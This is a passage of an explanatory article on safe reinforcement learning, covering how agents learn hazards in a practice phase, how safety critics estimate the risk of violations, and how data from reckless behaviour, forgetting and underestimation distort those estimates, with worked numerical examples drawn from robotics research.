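# Separating hazard learning from conservative deployment in reinforcement learning: when it helps

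## What does splitting training into a hazard-learning phase and a conservative phase mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. A program controlling a walking robot or a self-driving car has no data on what leads to a fall or a crash until it has experienced some, but gathering that data on the real machine can damage it or injure someone nearby.

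One answer is to split the training. In a hazard-learning phase, before the main task or before deployment, the program learns which states and actions lead to failure. The failures happen where they do little harm, either in simulation, in a practice environment where accidents are acceptable, or in accidents that engineers stage. During the conservative deployment that follows, the program keeps its estimated risk below a limit or gives bad outcomes more weight than the average.

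### The basic vocabulary

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (for a four-legged robot, its joint angles, tilt and speed), chooses an action (a set of motor commands) and receives a reward, a single number. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either one fixed action or a probability for each possible action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures the present step, from value, which measures the reward expected over the long run. A state can give no reward now and still have a high value because it usually leads to states that do.

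Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines "the long run" precisely using the return. This is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has the higher return. Murphy notes that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The value of a state is the expected return from it. This value depends on the policy, since the rewards the agent collects later depend on how it behaves.

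An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best never finds out whether another is better. Agents therefore explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse. *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which picks the actions the agent takes, from the target policy, which the agent is trying to learn. In off-policy learning these differ, so an agent can learn the value of behaving well while acting at random or from a log produced by a different controller. Hazard learning relies heavily on this because much of its data comes from behaviour that fails often, but the resulting estimates are for an agent that should almost never fail.

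### Exploration that does damage

Common exploration rules don't account for harm. Epsilon-greedy, for example, picks a random action some fixed fraction of the time, so a robot using it will eventually pick an action that makes it fall over. The underlying difficulty, according to García and Fernández (2014) in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, is that an agent exploring randomly without prior knowledge must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

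*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "safe exploration" as one of five research problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Engineers often handled such dangers with hand-written rules. For instance, a helicopter controller might override its learned policy and gain height whenever it came too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid.

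"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests the split in one sentence, under the label "simulated exploration". An agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. The paper adds that some real-world exploration will probably still be necessary, because simulators capture many complex situations imperfectly. The proposal had no experimental support at the time, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2020 or later.

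A hazard-learning phase cannot remove every kind of risk. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers and distinguished exploration risk from domain risk. A robot that walks into a hole because it has never met one faces exploration risk, which shrinks as it learns. Domain risk is part of the environment, such as the chance of slipping on a wet floor. The robot can learn where slips are likely, but that knowledge doesn't prevent them, so it needs conservative deployment to keep it away from places where a slip would matter.

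### Violations and the constrained problem

A violation occurs when the agent enters a state that the designers have defined as unsafe, such as a fall, a collision or a dropped object. *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe in this way, and counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is unsafe. This rule is strict, but it covers only the next step. A car travelling at motorway speed thirty metres from a wall has not yet collided, but it may already be unable to avoid a collision.

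The standard approach therefore limits risk over the whole future. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the usual form, the constrained Markov decision process. The environment returns a cost alongside the reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Where a violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the problem becomes:

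maximise the expected return, subject to: chance of a violation ≤ ε

Treating expected cost as the chance of a violation assumes that an episode (one run from a starting state to an end state) contains at most one violation. Suppose 100 episodes contain ten violations in total, at a cost of 1 each. The average cost is 0.1 per episode whether ten episodes contain one violation each or one episode contains all ten, but the share of episodes with a violation is 10 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) ends the episode at the first violation, so the total cost can never exceed 1 and, without discounting, its expected value is exactly the probability of a violation.

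Even so, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that a constrained problem of this type limits the average cost over many episodes and does not forbid any individual violation. Some applications need a constraint that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware. Such constraints are hard to meet with learning methods, and designers often enforce them with an external filter.

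### The safety critic

To respect a limit on risk, the agent needs an estimate of risk before it acts. A safety critic supplies one. It is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the chance of a future violation after action a in state s. Thananjeyan and colleagues train theirs with the same recursion that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, had used:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

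Here c is 1 if s is an unsafe state and 0 if it is not, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and E is the average over everything that might happen next. If the agent is already in an unsafe state, the risk is 1; otherwise it is the average risk one step later, reduced slightly by the discount. The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation.

Suppose a robot on a ledge considers a step that has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a fall and otherwise leaves the robot with a remaining risk of 5 per cent. With γ = 1, the risk of the step is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If the robot rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a risk threshold of 0.2, it may take this step. But the remaining risk is 5 per cent only if the robot walks carefully afterwards. If it walks carelessly, so that the remaining risk is 50 per cent, the risk of the step is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,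 and the robot must reject it.

The continuation policy is the behaviour assumed after the step, and it enters the formula through a′. Every risk estimate depends on this policy, so data from reckless early training can make a sound action look dangerous.

The discount also matters because Q equals the probability of any future violation only when γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, a fall certain to happen in ten steps scores only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A discounted critic therefore understates distant danger, and a threshold of 0.2 on its output does not limit the probability of failure to 20 per cent.

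The designer labels only the violations, such as falls, and doesn't have to specify in advance which other states are risky. The recursion passes risk estimates backwards from a fall to the stumble before it, and then to the step that caused the stumble. In practice, a neural network represents Q, and training moves its output towards the right-hand side of the recursion for each recorded transition.

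This works only where the network has data. If no recorded run went near the ledge, the network's output there is a guess. Coverage means how much of the dangerous and near-dangerous region the data contain. *EigenSafe* (2025) learns its safety estimates from labelled failures in a different way but lists the same limitation. Where data are scarce, the method may fail to tell a safe region from an unfamiliar one.

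### Where the split can fall

The split can run between environments, between policies or between attitudes to risk, and one system may combine several of these.

A split by environment puts the agent in a different environment for each phase. Srinivasan and colleagues let their agent fail in a practice environment, then move it to the real task along with the critic it learned in practice. In their formal set-up, both environments share the same states, actions and definition of a violation, but the dynamics, rewards and starting states may differ. What the critic learned can carry over because the definition of a violation is the same, though the transfer can go wrong when the dynamics differ.

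A split by policy divides the work between a task policy and a recovery policy, which takes over when risk is high and steers back to safer states. Recovery RL is named after this design, which is still in use. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a robot trains offline on existing data and then improves its task policy through live practice. A learned world model predicts the cost of failure over the next few steps, and the recovery policy acts when that prediction passes a threshold. Using two policies doesn't require two stages of training, since both could learn together from the start. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues chose to add a hazard-learning phase, in which the critic and the recovery policy train on staged failures before the task begins.

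When training is split by risk attitude, the agent is bold while it learns and cautious afterwards. This can be done without changing the environment or the number of policies. García and Fernández start from a safe but mediocre helicopter controller and add random noise to its actions, with the amount of noise setting how bold the agent is. Without noise, the helicopter never crashes but also never finds a better way to fly. Adding noise leads to more discoveries, but also to more crashes.

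Caution can mean a lower risk threshold or a different objective. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list several alternatives to the expected return, including the worst-case return, the variance and CVaR (conditional value at risk), which is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. If one policy scores 10 in 95 episodes out of 100 and −90 in the other five, and another always scores 4, the first has the higher average, 5. But over the worst tenth of episodes the first averages −40 and the second still averages 4, so an agent that maximises CVaR at that level picks the second.

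### Learning the task and its hazards together

The alternative to a separate hazard-learning phase is single-phase training, in which the agent learns the task and its hazards together from one stream of experience. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common way to do this, in which the agent maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, so λ is the penalty weight on violations. The training algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, to find the value at which the agent just respects the limit.

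A single stream of experience changes as the agent improves. Early on the robot falls constantly, and later it hardly falls at all, so new examples of failure become rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore stores unsafe experience in a separate buffer and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. *EigenSafe* reports that when the policy and the safety estimate develop together, the estimate may rate some areas as safer than they are before the policy has settled. These points give some reason to expect that a separate phase would help, but they don't measure how much.

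The receding-horizon critic was trained on the task and its hazards in a single run. At deployment, it applies CVaR to its own safety estimates and uses the resulting pessimistic estimate to filter actions. Conservative deployment therefore does not require a separate hazard-learning phase, and an experiment showing that caution helps does not establish that such a phase is useful.

### What a comparison can test

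Many experiments report that a two-phase agent had fewer violations than the baselines. Whether this is evidence for the hazard-learning phase depends on which baselines were used.

An experimenter can test the effect of the hazard-learning phase by training the same agent with and without it, while keeping the algorithm, task and deployment rule the same. The phase supplies extra experience, so a strict test would give the single-phase agent an equal amount of additional training. The phase also produces violations. Leaving them out of the total is reasonable if they happened in a simulator, but much less so if they broke real robots.

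A different comparison gives every method the same failure data and varies how each method uses it. In *Recovery RL*, most of the rival methods received a safety critic pretrained on the same recorded failures. Because those rivals also benefited from the hazard-learning phase, Recovery RL's lead over them is evidence for its way of using the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise put every method through the same practice stage, including an agent with no safety critic. Their experiment isolates the critic's contribution but does not test the effect of the phase.

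The remaining comparison is between a safe method and an agent that ignores safety, such as the "Unconstrained" baseline in *Recovery RL*, which maximises task reward alone. If the safe method does better, we know that its components together beat taking no precautions, but not how much the hazard-learning phase, the critic and the recovery policy each contributed. A single-phase agent with a well-chosen penalty might have done just as well.

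*Recovery RL* contains all three comparisons but gives them very unequal emphasis. Its headline result is that its method outperforms the next best earlier one. The evidence on the hazard-learning phase comes from an ablation, a rerun with one component removed, in which the critic and the recovery policy start the task without training on the recorded failures.

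## Why enter danger at all, and what does it do to the value estimates?

A safety critic cannot learn about danger from data that contain no violations. If every step has a cost of 0, an estimate of zero risk everywhere satisfies the critic's recursion, even for a step that leads off a cliff. Some agent therefore has to fail somewhere to supply the data. The failures needed depend on how the finished agent will behave, and experience from an agent that fails often can produce estimates that are wrong for one that rarely fails.

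### Which dangers the data must contain

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as with the speeding car close to a wall. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) therefore call an action viable only if the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. At one height in their toy model of a hovering spaceship, only one of three actions is viable. A complete safety constraint would permit every viable action in every state and forbid the rest.

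Learning all of that takes a lot of data. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, showed that an agent can need less if it always takes the permitted action closest to the one its nominal policy would choose. The nominal policy is what the agent would do if safety were no concern.

Suppose a hovering craft's nominal policy calls for a thrust of 0.5, but in this state any thrust below 0.6 eventually leads to a crash. The agent should choose 0.6, the safe thrust closest to 0.5. To do so, it needs a constraint that permits 0.6 and forbids everything from 0.4 up to just under 0.6, since those thrusts are dangerous and at least as close to 0.5. If the constraint wrongly permits a thrust of 0.2, which would also crash the craft, the agent still chooses 0.6 because it is closer to 0.5.

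Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the dangerous actions that the constraint must forbid. Their theorem covers constraints that permit the best safe action in every state from which failure is avoidable. Under such a constraint, the agent behaves exactly as it would with perfect knowledge of the danger if and only if the constraint forbids the whole critical set.

A greedy agent, which follows its current constraint and never experiments, can therefore collect the data it needs. As long as the constraint permits critical actions, the agent takes one, eventually fails, and learns to forbid it. Any dangerous actions it never tries are ones it would not have chosen anyway.

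If the constraint instead wrongly forbids the thrust of 0.6, the agent never tries it and never learns that it is safe. Massiani and colleagues use a learning algorithm from Heim and colleagues, whose guarantee needs optimistic initialisation, meaning that the agent starts by treating every viable action as permitted. It then has to learn to exclude dangerous actions but never has to restore safe ones. The guarantee also needs unlimited sampling, in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. Heim and colleagues call both conditions impractical and note that optimism encourages visits to the failure states. Their own algorithm uses an optimistic estimate to compute the learning targets and a cautious one to choose actions, which reduces failures but gives up the guarantee.

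The 2021 experiment met neither condition, so it is a demonstration rather than a test of the guarantee. The agent controlled a simulated craft with one state variable and one action, starting from a deliberately cautious constraint. Over 20 episodes of at most ten steps, it collected 196 samples and failed four times, last in episode 15. Its final choices differed from the ideal by 2 per cent of the action range on average and 10 per cent at most, even though its constraint still excluded 43 per cent of the viable set.

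Massiani and colleagues then replaced the nominal policy with one that picks actions at random, and kept the algorithm and the number of episodes the same. Every dangerous action now belonged to the critical set, because a random policy could try any of them. The constraint grew towards the full viable set, and after 197 samples it was still 9 per cent short.

These results partly count against a separate hazard-learning phase, because an agent working on its own task runs into the failures that matter to it without special exploration. But it has those failures while doing the task, when four crashes in 20 episodes may be unacceptable. The proof also assumes a fixed nominal policy. When the policy changes, the critical set changes too, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how much more data a changing policy needs. A hazard-learning phase usually comes before the task policy has settled,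 so its designers must either guess which dangers will matter later or cover them broadly, as the random policy did. Broad coverage was practical with one state variable, but the number of samples needed grows very quickly as variables are added.

### How an agent forgets its hazards

Collecting the right failures once may not be enough for an agent to keep avoiding them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate action values with a neural network, kept returning to disasters they had already learned to avoid.

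One test game, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a slope at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, with some random noise, and receives its position as the reward. A player who passes 1 falls off, and the episode ends. The best strategy is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but as training went on, it drifted into always moving right and began to fall again.

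The network's value estimates near the edge become too high because the agent has stopped falling. The network trains on samples of past experience, and an agent that no longer falls adds only safe steps to the store. If the store has a fixed size, the falls eventually drop out of it. If it keeps everything, they become an ever smaller share of each sample. Nothing then corrects the estimates near the edge, and they drift upwards because higher positions give higher rewards everywhere else on the slope. Raising the penalty for a fall doesn't help, since the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls. A lookup table avoids the problem because it has a separate entry for each action in each state, so updating one entry doesn't change the others.

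Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and states that did not. The agent stores the dangerous states permanently. It subtracts a multiple of the predicted danger from the value of entering a state. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model permanently stopped falling within 14 runs, while otherwise identical DQNs kept falling. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agents with a fear model scored more points but lost lives about as often as those without one.

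In a hazard-learning phase, data about the approach to a failure can be more useful than extra copies of the failure itself. In the same experiments, when the researchers replayed the catastrophes more often without a fear model, the DQN did no better. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, early versions with a short prediction window still failed on some runs. On those runs, the model predicted danger only for the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. A window of 20 steps worked better, and the more successful runs often produced moderate danger estimates, between 0.1 and 0.5, well before any crisis.

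Forgetting remains a problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* cites it as the reason for storing unsafe experience separately, since without control over the mix of safe and unsafe experience, the critic overfits to the current stage of training and loses earlier failure modes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared methods on tasks that change during training. Three standard constrained methods had lower safety costs than PPO, a widely used algorithm with no safety limit, but showed more forgetting than methods designed to retain old skills. Replaying old experience reduced forgetting but produced the lowest final reward. A constrained method that also discourages changes to the network's important weights had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting, with some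 loss of reward.

A hazard-learning phase alone does not protect an agent permanently. If the critic keeps training on mostly safe task experience, early failures make up less and less of its training data. Engineers can prevent this by including some of these failures in every batch. They can also freeze the critic after the first phase, but then it cannot correct its mistakes.

### How reckless data makes a careful step look dangerous

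Retained data can also mislead the agent, because every risk estimate depends on the continuation policy. A longer version of the ledge example shows how large the error can be. Stepping onto the ledge is now harmless in itself, but the robot must then take three more steps along it. At each one, it can place its foot carefully, with a 1 per cent chance of falling, or carelessly, with a 59 per cent chance. If it chooses between the two with equal probability, its chance of falling at each step is 30 per cent, the average of the two.

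With γ = 1, the critic's recursion builds up the total risk from the far end of the ledge:

| Steps remaining | Random walker | Careful walker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.657 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.03 |

Both totals are correct. A random walker that steps onto the ledge falls about two times in three, and a careful one falls about three times in a hundred. But if engineers train a critic on the random walker's runs and install it in the careful robot with a risk threshold of 0.1, the robot will not step onto a ledge that it would cross safely 97 per cent of the time.

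Diluting the reckless data with an equal number of runs from the other walker isn't enough. If the critic learns from what happened next in the record, its estimate is the average of the two walkers' totals, about 0.34, which is still too high for the robot to proceed. The estimate falls below 0.1 only when reckless runs make up less than about 11 per cent of the record.

Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem when designing their critic, which needs varied data that includes unsafe behavior, but also next actions like those a safe agent would take.

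### Visiting more often and continuing differently

With a lookup table, the quantity of reckless experience doesn't distort the value estimates. The table's entry for stepping onto the ledge is an average over what followed that step. After 100 runs of the random walker, the entry will be 0.657, give or take about 0.05, and after 10,000 runs, 0.657, give or take about 0.005. More visits make the estimate more precise without moving it towards 0.03 or away from it. Visits to other places on the map don't enter this average.

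*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that tabular Q-learning from a fixed log converges to the optimal values for the environment as represented in the log. How often each logged transition is sampled does not affect the limit, provided every transition has some chance of selection and the updates continue indefinitely.

The same log gives a different estimate if the recursion assumes a different next action. The random walker stepped carefully about half the time, so the log contains careful steps at every position on the ledge, 1 per cent of which ended in a fall. If the critic computes its target from the entry for a careful next step, instead of from whatever the random walker did next, the estimate for stepping onto the ledge is 0.03.

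Visit frequency does matter with a neural network, because the network doesn't keep a separate entry for each action. Training minimises the average error over the recorded data, so the network fits common situations more closely than rare ones. Suppose two states have true risks of 0.02 and 0.40 but are so similar that a small network gives them the same output. If 95 per cent of the data come from the first, the best single output is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039. An agent that avoids states with an estimated risk above 0.1 would then enter the dangerous one. If the data divide evenly, the best output is 0.21 and the agent avoids both.

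Value estimates may be arbitrarily wrong for actions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The experiment measured reward, not risk, but a safety critic trained by the same kind of recursion can make the same error. Reweighting the data towards the current policy does not solve the problem, because weights cannot supply missing actions. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats the point seven years later.

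### False alarms and false reassurance

These errors fall into two kinds with very different consequences. In a false alarm, the estimate is above the threshold even though the deployed agent could take the action safely, as in the refusal at the ledge. In false reassurance, the estimate is below the threshold even though the action is too dangerous. Reckless continuations cause false alarms. Missing data can cause either error, but it is the main concern for false reassurance, because when the training data contain no failures in some region, nothing in particular trains the network to predict them there.

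An agent that keeps learning corrects overestimates of value more readily than underestimates. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids whatever has a poor estimated value. The learner soon discovers when it has rated an option too highly, but it never collects the data that would show it had rated one too low. Denrell proves that the bias persists even if the learner only samples the poorly rated option less often. An exaggerated estimate of the risk at the ledge therefore tends to last, because a robot that refuses the ledge learns nothing more about it. A robot that underrates the danger steps out, eventually falls, and raises its risk estimate.

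An agent commits a violation each time it corrects an estimate that wrongly treats a hazard as safe. An agent trained only on a fixed log makes no corrections of either kind until someone deploys it.

Critics can also underestimate danger in places the agent has already visited. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this underestimation during training in two established single-phase methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. It compared each critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 fresh episodes of the same policy. The estimates were consistently and substantially too low across several environments.

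The researchers attribute this to selecting the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. Each estimate is correct on average, but an agent that picks the lower one gets 0.15 only if both are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Its chosen estimate therefore averages 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. The recursion then passes this underestimate back to earlier states, where picking the lowest estimate again biases the result downward.

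Underestimation matters more in a safety critic than in a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that an agent that maximises reward still chooses correctly if all its estimates are too low, provided they stay in the right order. But a safety critic's estimates are compared with a fixed risk threshold, so their size matters as well as their order. If every estimate is half the true risk, the agent accepts actions twice as dangerous as the limit allows, even though it ranks them correctly.

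### Using the deployed policy's next action

The most direct way to fix the false alarm at the ledge, as in the worked example, is to keep the old transitions but compute each target with the action that the deployed policy would take next. If the agent will filter its actions through the critic, the filter is part of that policy, so the next action must be one that the filter would allow.

This corrects false alarms caused by reckless continuations and needs no new experience, but the log must contain the deployed policy's actions. If the random walker had never placed a foot carefully, the critic would have to extrapolate the value of a careful step, and an extrapolation error would replace the false alarm.

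The safety critic's learning target also changes during training. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) train a task policy and a safety critic together, and evaluate safety under the current policy. They note that a tiny change in the estimated values can completely change the best action, and with it the safety of everything that leads up to that action. They therefore update the safety estimate on a faster timescale than the task values, so that the critic can track the policy. They analyse convergence for finite tabular problems and use neural networks in their continuous control experiments.

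### Keeping only recent data

Another approach keeps the target unchanged and trains the critic only on runs of the current policy, so the recorded continuations already come from the policy being evaluated. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) does a version of this with a model that predicts how many steps separate a state from the next unsafe one. When used with on-policy algorithms, the model's buffer discards samples from older policies so that the distances describe agents similar to the current one.

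Discarding old runs also corrects false alarms, and it doesn't require values for unrecorded actions. But it reduces coverage. The discarded runs are often the ones that contain failures, and a critic trained without them can forget its hazards, as Lipton and colleagues described. Their remedy, a permanent store of dangerous states, guards against false reassurance but can cause false alarms. A state enters the store because an earlier policy failed soon after reaching it, and it stays there even if the current policy would pass through it safely.

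Data from a safe policy alone can be too narrow even when they are fresh. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A critic evaluates the actions of a task policy and adjusts any that appear unsafe. The critic is usually trained on runs of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, so its training data include hardly any of the actions it will have to evaluate.

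To test the effect, they trained one critic on only the safety policy's runs and another on an equal mix of runs from the safety and task policies, keeping the rest of the method the same. They then had the robot attempt a lift that always spilled the sweets when nothing intervened. With the first critic, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20 per cent of trials. With the second, it had fewer violations and slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it. The test was small, with ten plotted runs per method.

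Nakamura and colleagues' mixture improves coverage without simply bringing back the ledge problem, because the task runs come from the policy the robot will use, not from random behaviour. However, the researchers pair each task action with a next action from the same policy, so the target may still exaggerate the danger where that policy is reckless and the filter would have intervened.

### Judging a path by its worst state

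The critics so far estimate the chance of a violation or a total cost. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid failure, supplies a different target. It needs a margin for each state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. In the notation that Nakamura and colleagues use, with s′ for the next state and deterministic dynamics, the value of a state is:

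V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

The value is the smallest margin along the future path, provided the agent always takes the safest available action. A robot that can keep margins of 30, 12, 5 and 20 centimetres has a value of 5 centimetres. The margins are not summed, so extra steps with larger margins do not lower the value.

The maximisation in this formula stops data from reckless behaviour from making a careful action look dangerous. If the random walker's next move took it from 12 centimetres short of the edge to 4 centimetres past it, a worst-state target that followed the walker's own actions would give −4, which is as pessimistic as the ordinary critic's estimate. Choosing the safest next action instead gives 5. Switching to a worst-state target therefore corrects false alarms only if it also changes which actions are assumed to follow.

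Value estimates that assume the safest possible continuation can make a state look safer than it is. A value of 5 means that some policy can stay 5 centimetres from the edge. That estimate is right if a recovery policy that good will take over, but too optimistic if an ordinary task policy keeps running. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the worst-state recursion for one given policy, and Rao and colleagues use such a policy-specific value in their joint training. They distinguish the states from which the current policy stays safe from the generally larger set from which some policy could.

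Learning adds a difficulty of its own. Without a discount, repeated updates of this formula need not settle on a single answer, so the usual learning version blends in the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) margin(s) + γ min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

As γ approaches 1, this approaches the original. At lower values of γ, it can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose a robot has a margin of 5 now, but every action leads to a permanent failure state with a margin of −1. With γ = 0.8, its value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2, which is positive and so counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, it is −0.94, which is correctly negative. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions that change the meaning of the value to achieve convergence, and proposes an update that preserves which states count as safe.

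The worst-state target is also less convenient for the designer. Its output is a distance, not a probability, so a limit such as "at most a 10 per cent chance of falling" can't be translated directly. It also works best with a margin that shrinks gradually as danger approaches, but people usually label only whether a failure has happened. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on such labels, its output jumped abruptly at the boundary and gave little warning beforehand. Adding a penalty on steep changes cut the largest jumps by 86 per cent in a simulated driving task. A worst-state critic also needs coverage as much as any other critic does. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists catastrophic forgetting and the large number of samples required among the method's unsolved problems.

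### Asking several critics

Ensembles of separately trained critics address false reassurance. The critics' estimates tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, and the agent uses a figure towards the high end.

Suppose four critics estimate the risk of an unfamiliar action as 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.08, so an agent using the mean would accept the action under a threshold of 0.1. It would reject the action if it used either the mean plus one standard deviation, about 0.15, or the maximum, 0.20. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the mean plus a weighted standard deviation. It reports that SAC-Lag, a standard constrained method that learns from stored data, severely underestimated its costs and often exceeded its limit, while the adjusted estimate was an approximate upper bound on the true cost. *Don't Trade Off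 Safety* applies the same adjustment to fixed logs and acknowledges that this leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the maximum of four critics at deployment, so that one low estimate cannot get a dangerous action accepted. It describes this as a heuristic. The critics can all make the same error, and if all four estimates are too low, so is the maximum. Another way to steady the estimates is to use critics that predict a distribution of costs and leave out part of it, as Li and Kooij (2026) do in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*.

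Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues against basing pessimism on disagreement between critics. Such disagreement mostly reflects a lack of data, and an agent that avoids whatever it lacks data on will never gather that data. Özalp instead bases pessimism on the randomness in the learning targets, which a single critic can estimate. The proposal concerns ordinary reward-seeking agents. The objection is stronger for a hazard-learning phase, where the agent is meant to visit unfamiliar danger, than for conservative deployment, where it usually aims to avoid the unfamiliar. An agent could reasonably ignore its critics' disagreement while learning about hazards and act on it during deployment.

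Pessimism also has to apply to the right states. Gao and colleagues correct their underestimates by keeping a memory of recent unsafe states and raising a state's estimated cost according to how closely it resembles them. When they instead added a constant 3, 5 or 15 to every estimate, performance fell, and the agent broke its limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

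An ensemble would not correct the robot's false alarm at the ledge. The random walker's log contains plenty of data on the ledge, so four critics trained on its continuations would all estimate the risk at about 0.66. Taking the highest of the four estimates would make the false alarm slightly worse.

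## Does learning hazards in a practice environment make later learning safer?

Agents that first fail in a practice environment that tolerates failure have usually committed fewer violations while learning a new task than the agents they were compared with. But in the best-known experiments, the comparison agents had also practised, so the results mainly show the value of using that experience cautiously. Fewer experiments include agents that never practised, and most of those vary other factors besides practice.

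### How SQRL carries a critic to a new task

In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the agent fails in a practice task and then reuses its critic in a target task. A failure ends the episode in both tasks.

During practice, the agent learns a task policy and a safety critic together. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as high scores, which gives the critic a wider range of examples. After each round of policy training, the agent makes new runs in which the critic removes any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The critic then trains on a small store of these recent runs, because older, more reckless runs would make careful actions look dangerous, as in the ledge example.

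SQRL allows failures during practice, and the agent deliberately favours actions close to the risk limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and four possible actions have estimated risks of 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.30. The agent rejects the action at 0.30 and takes the one at 0.09. Actions like this are useful for training because a small error in their estimated risk would change the decision.

On the target task, the agent still rejects the action at 0.30, but it uses its task policy to choose among the other three. If every candidate is above the threshold, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode. Training also penalises the policy for favouring actions that the critic rates as too risky. The published algorithm for this phase updates the policy but not the critic, so any errors the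 critic acquired in practice remain.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk of failure stays below the threshold throughout learning on the target task, but the proof needs strong assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the agent meets in the target task.
- Every safe state offers a way to reach another safe state.
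- An action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.1, a single step with a 5 per cent chance of a fall violates the last assumption. The researchers make these assumptions only for the analysis, not for their experiments.

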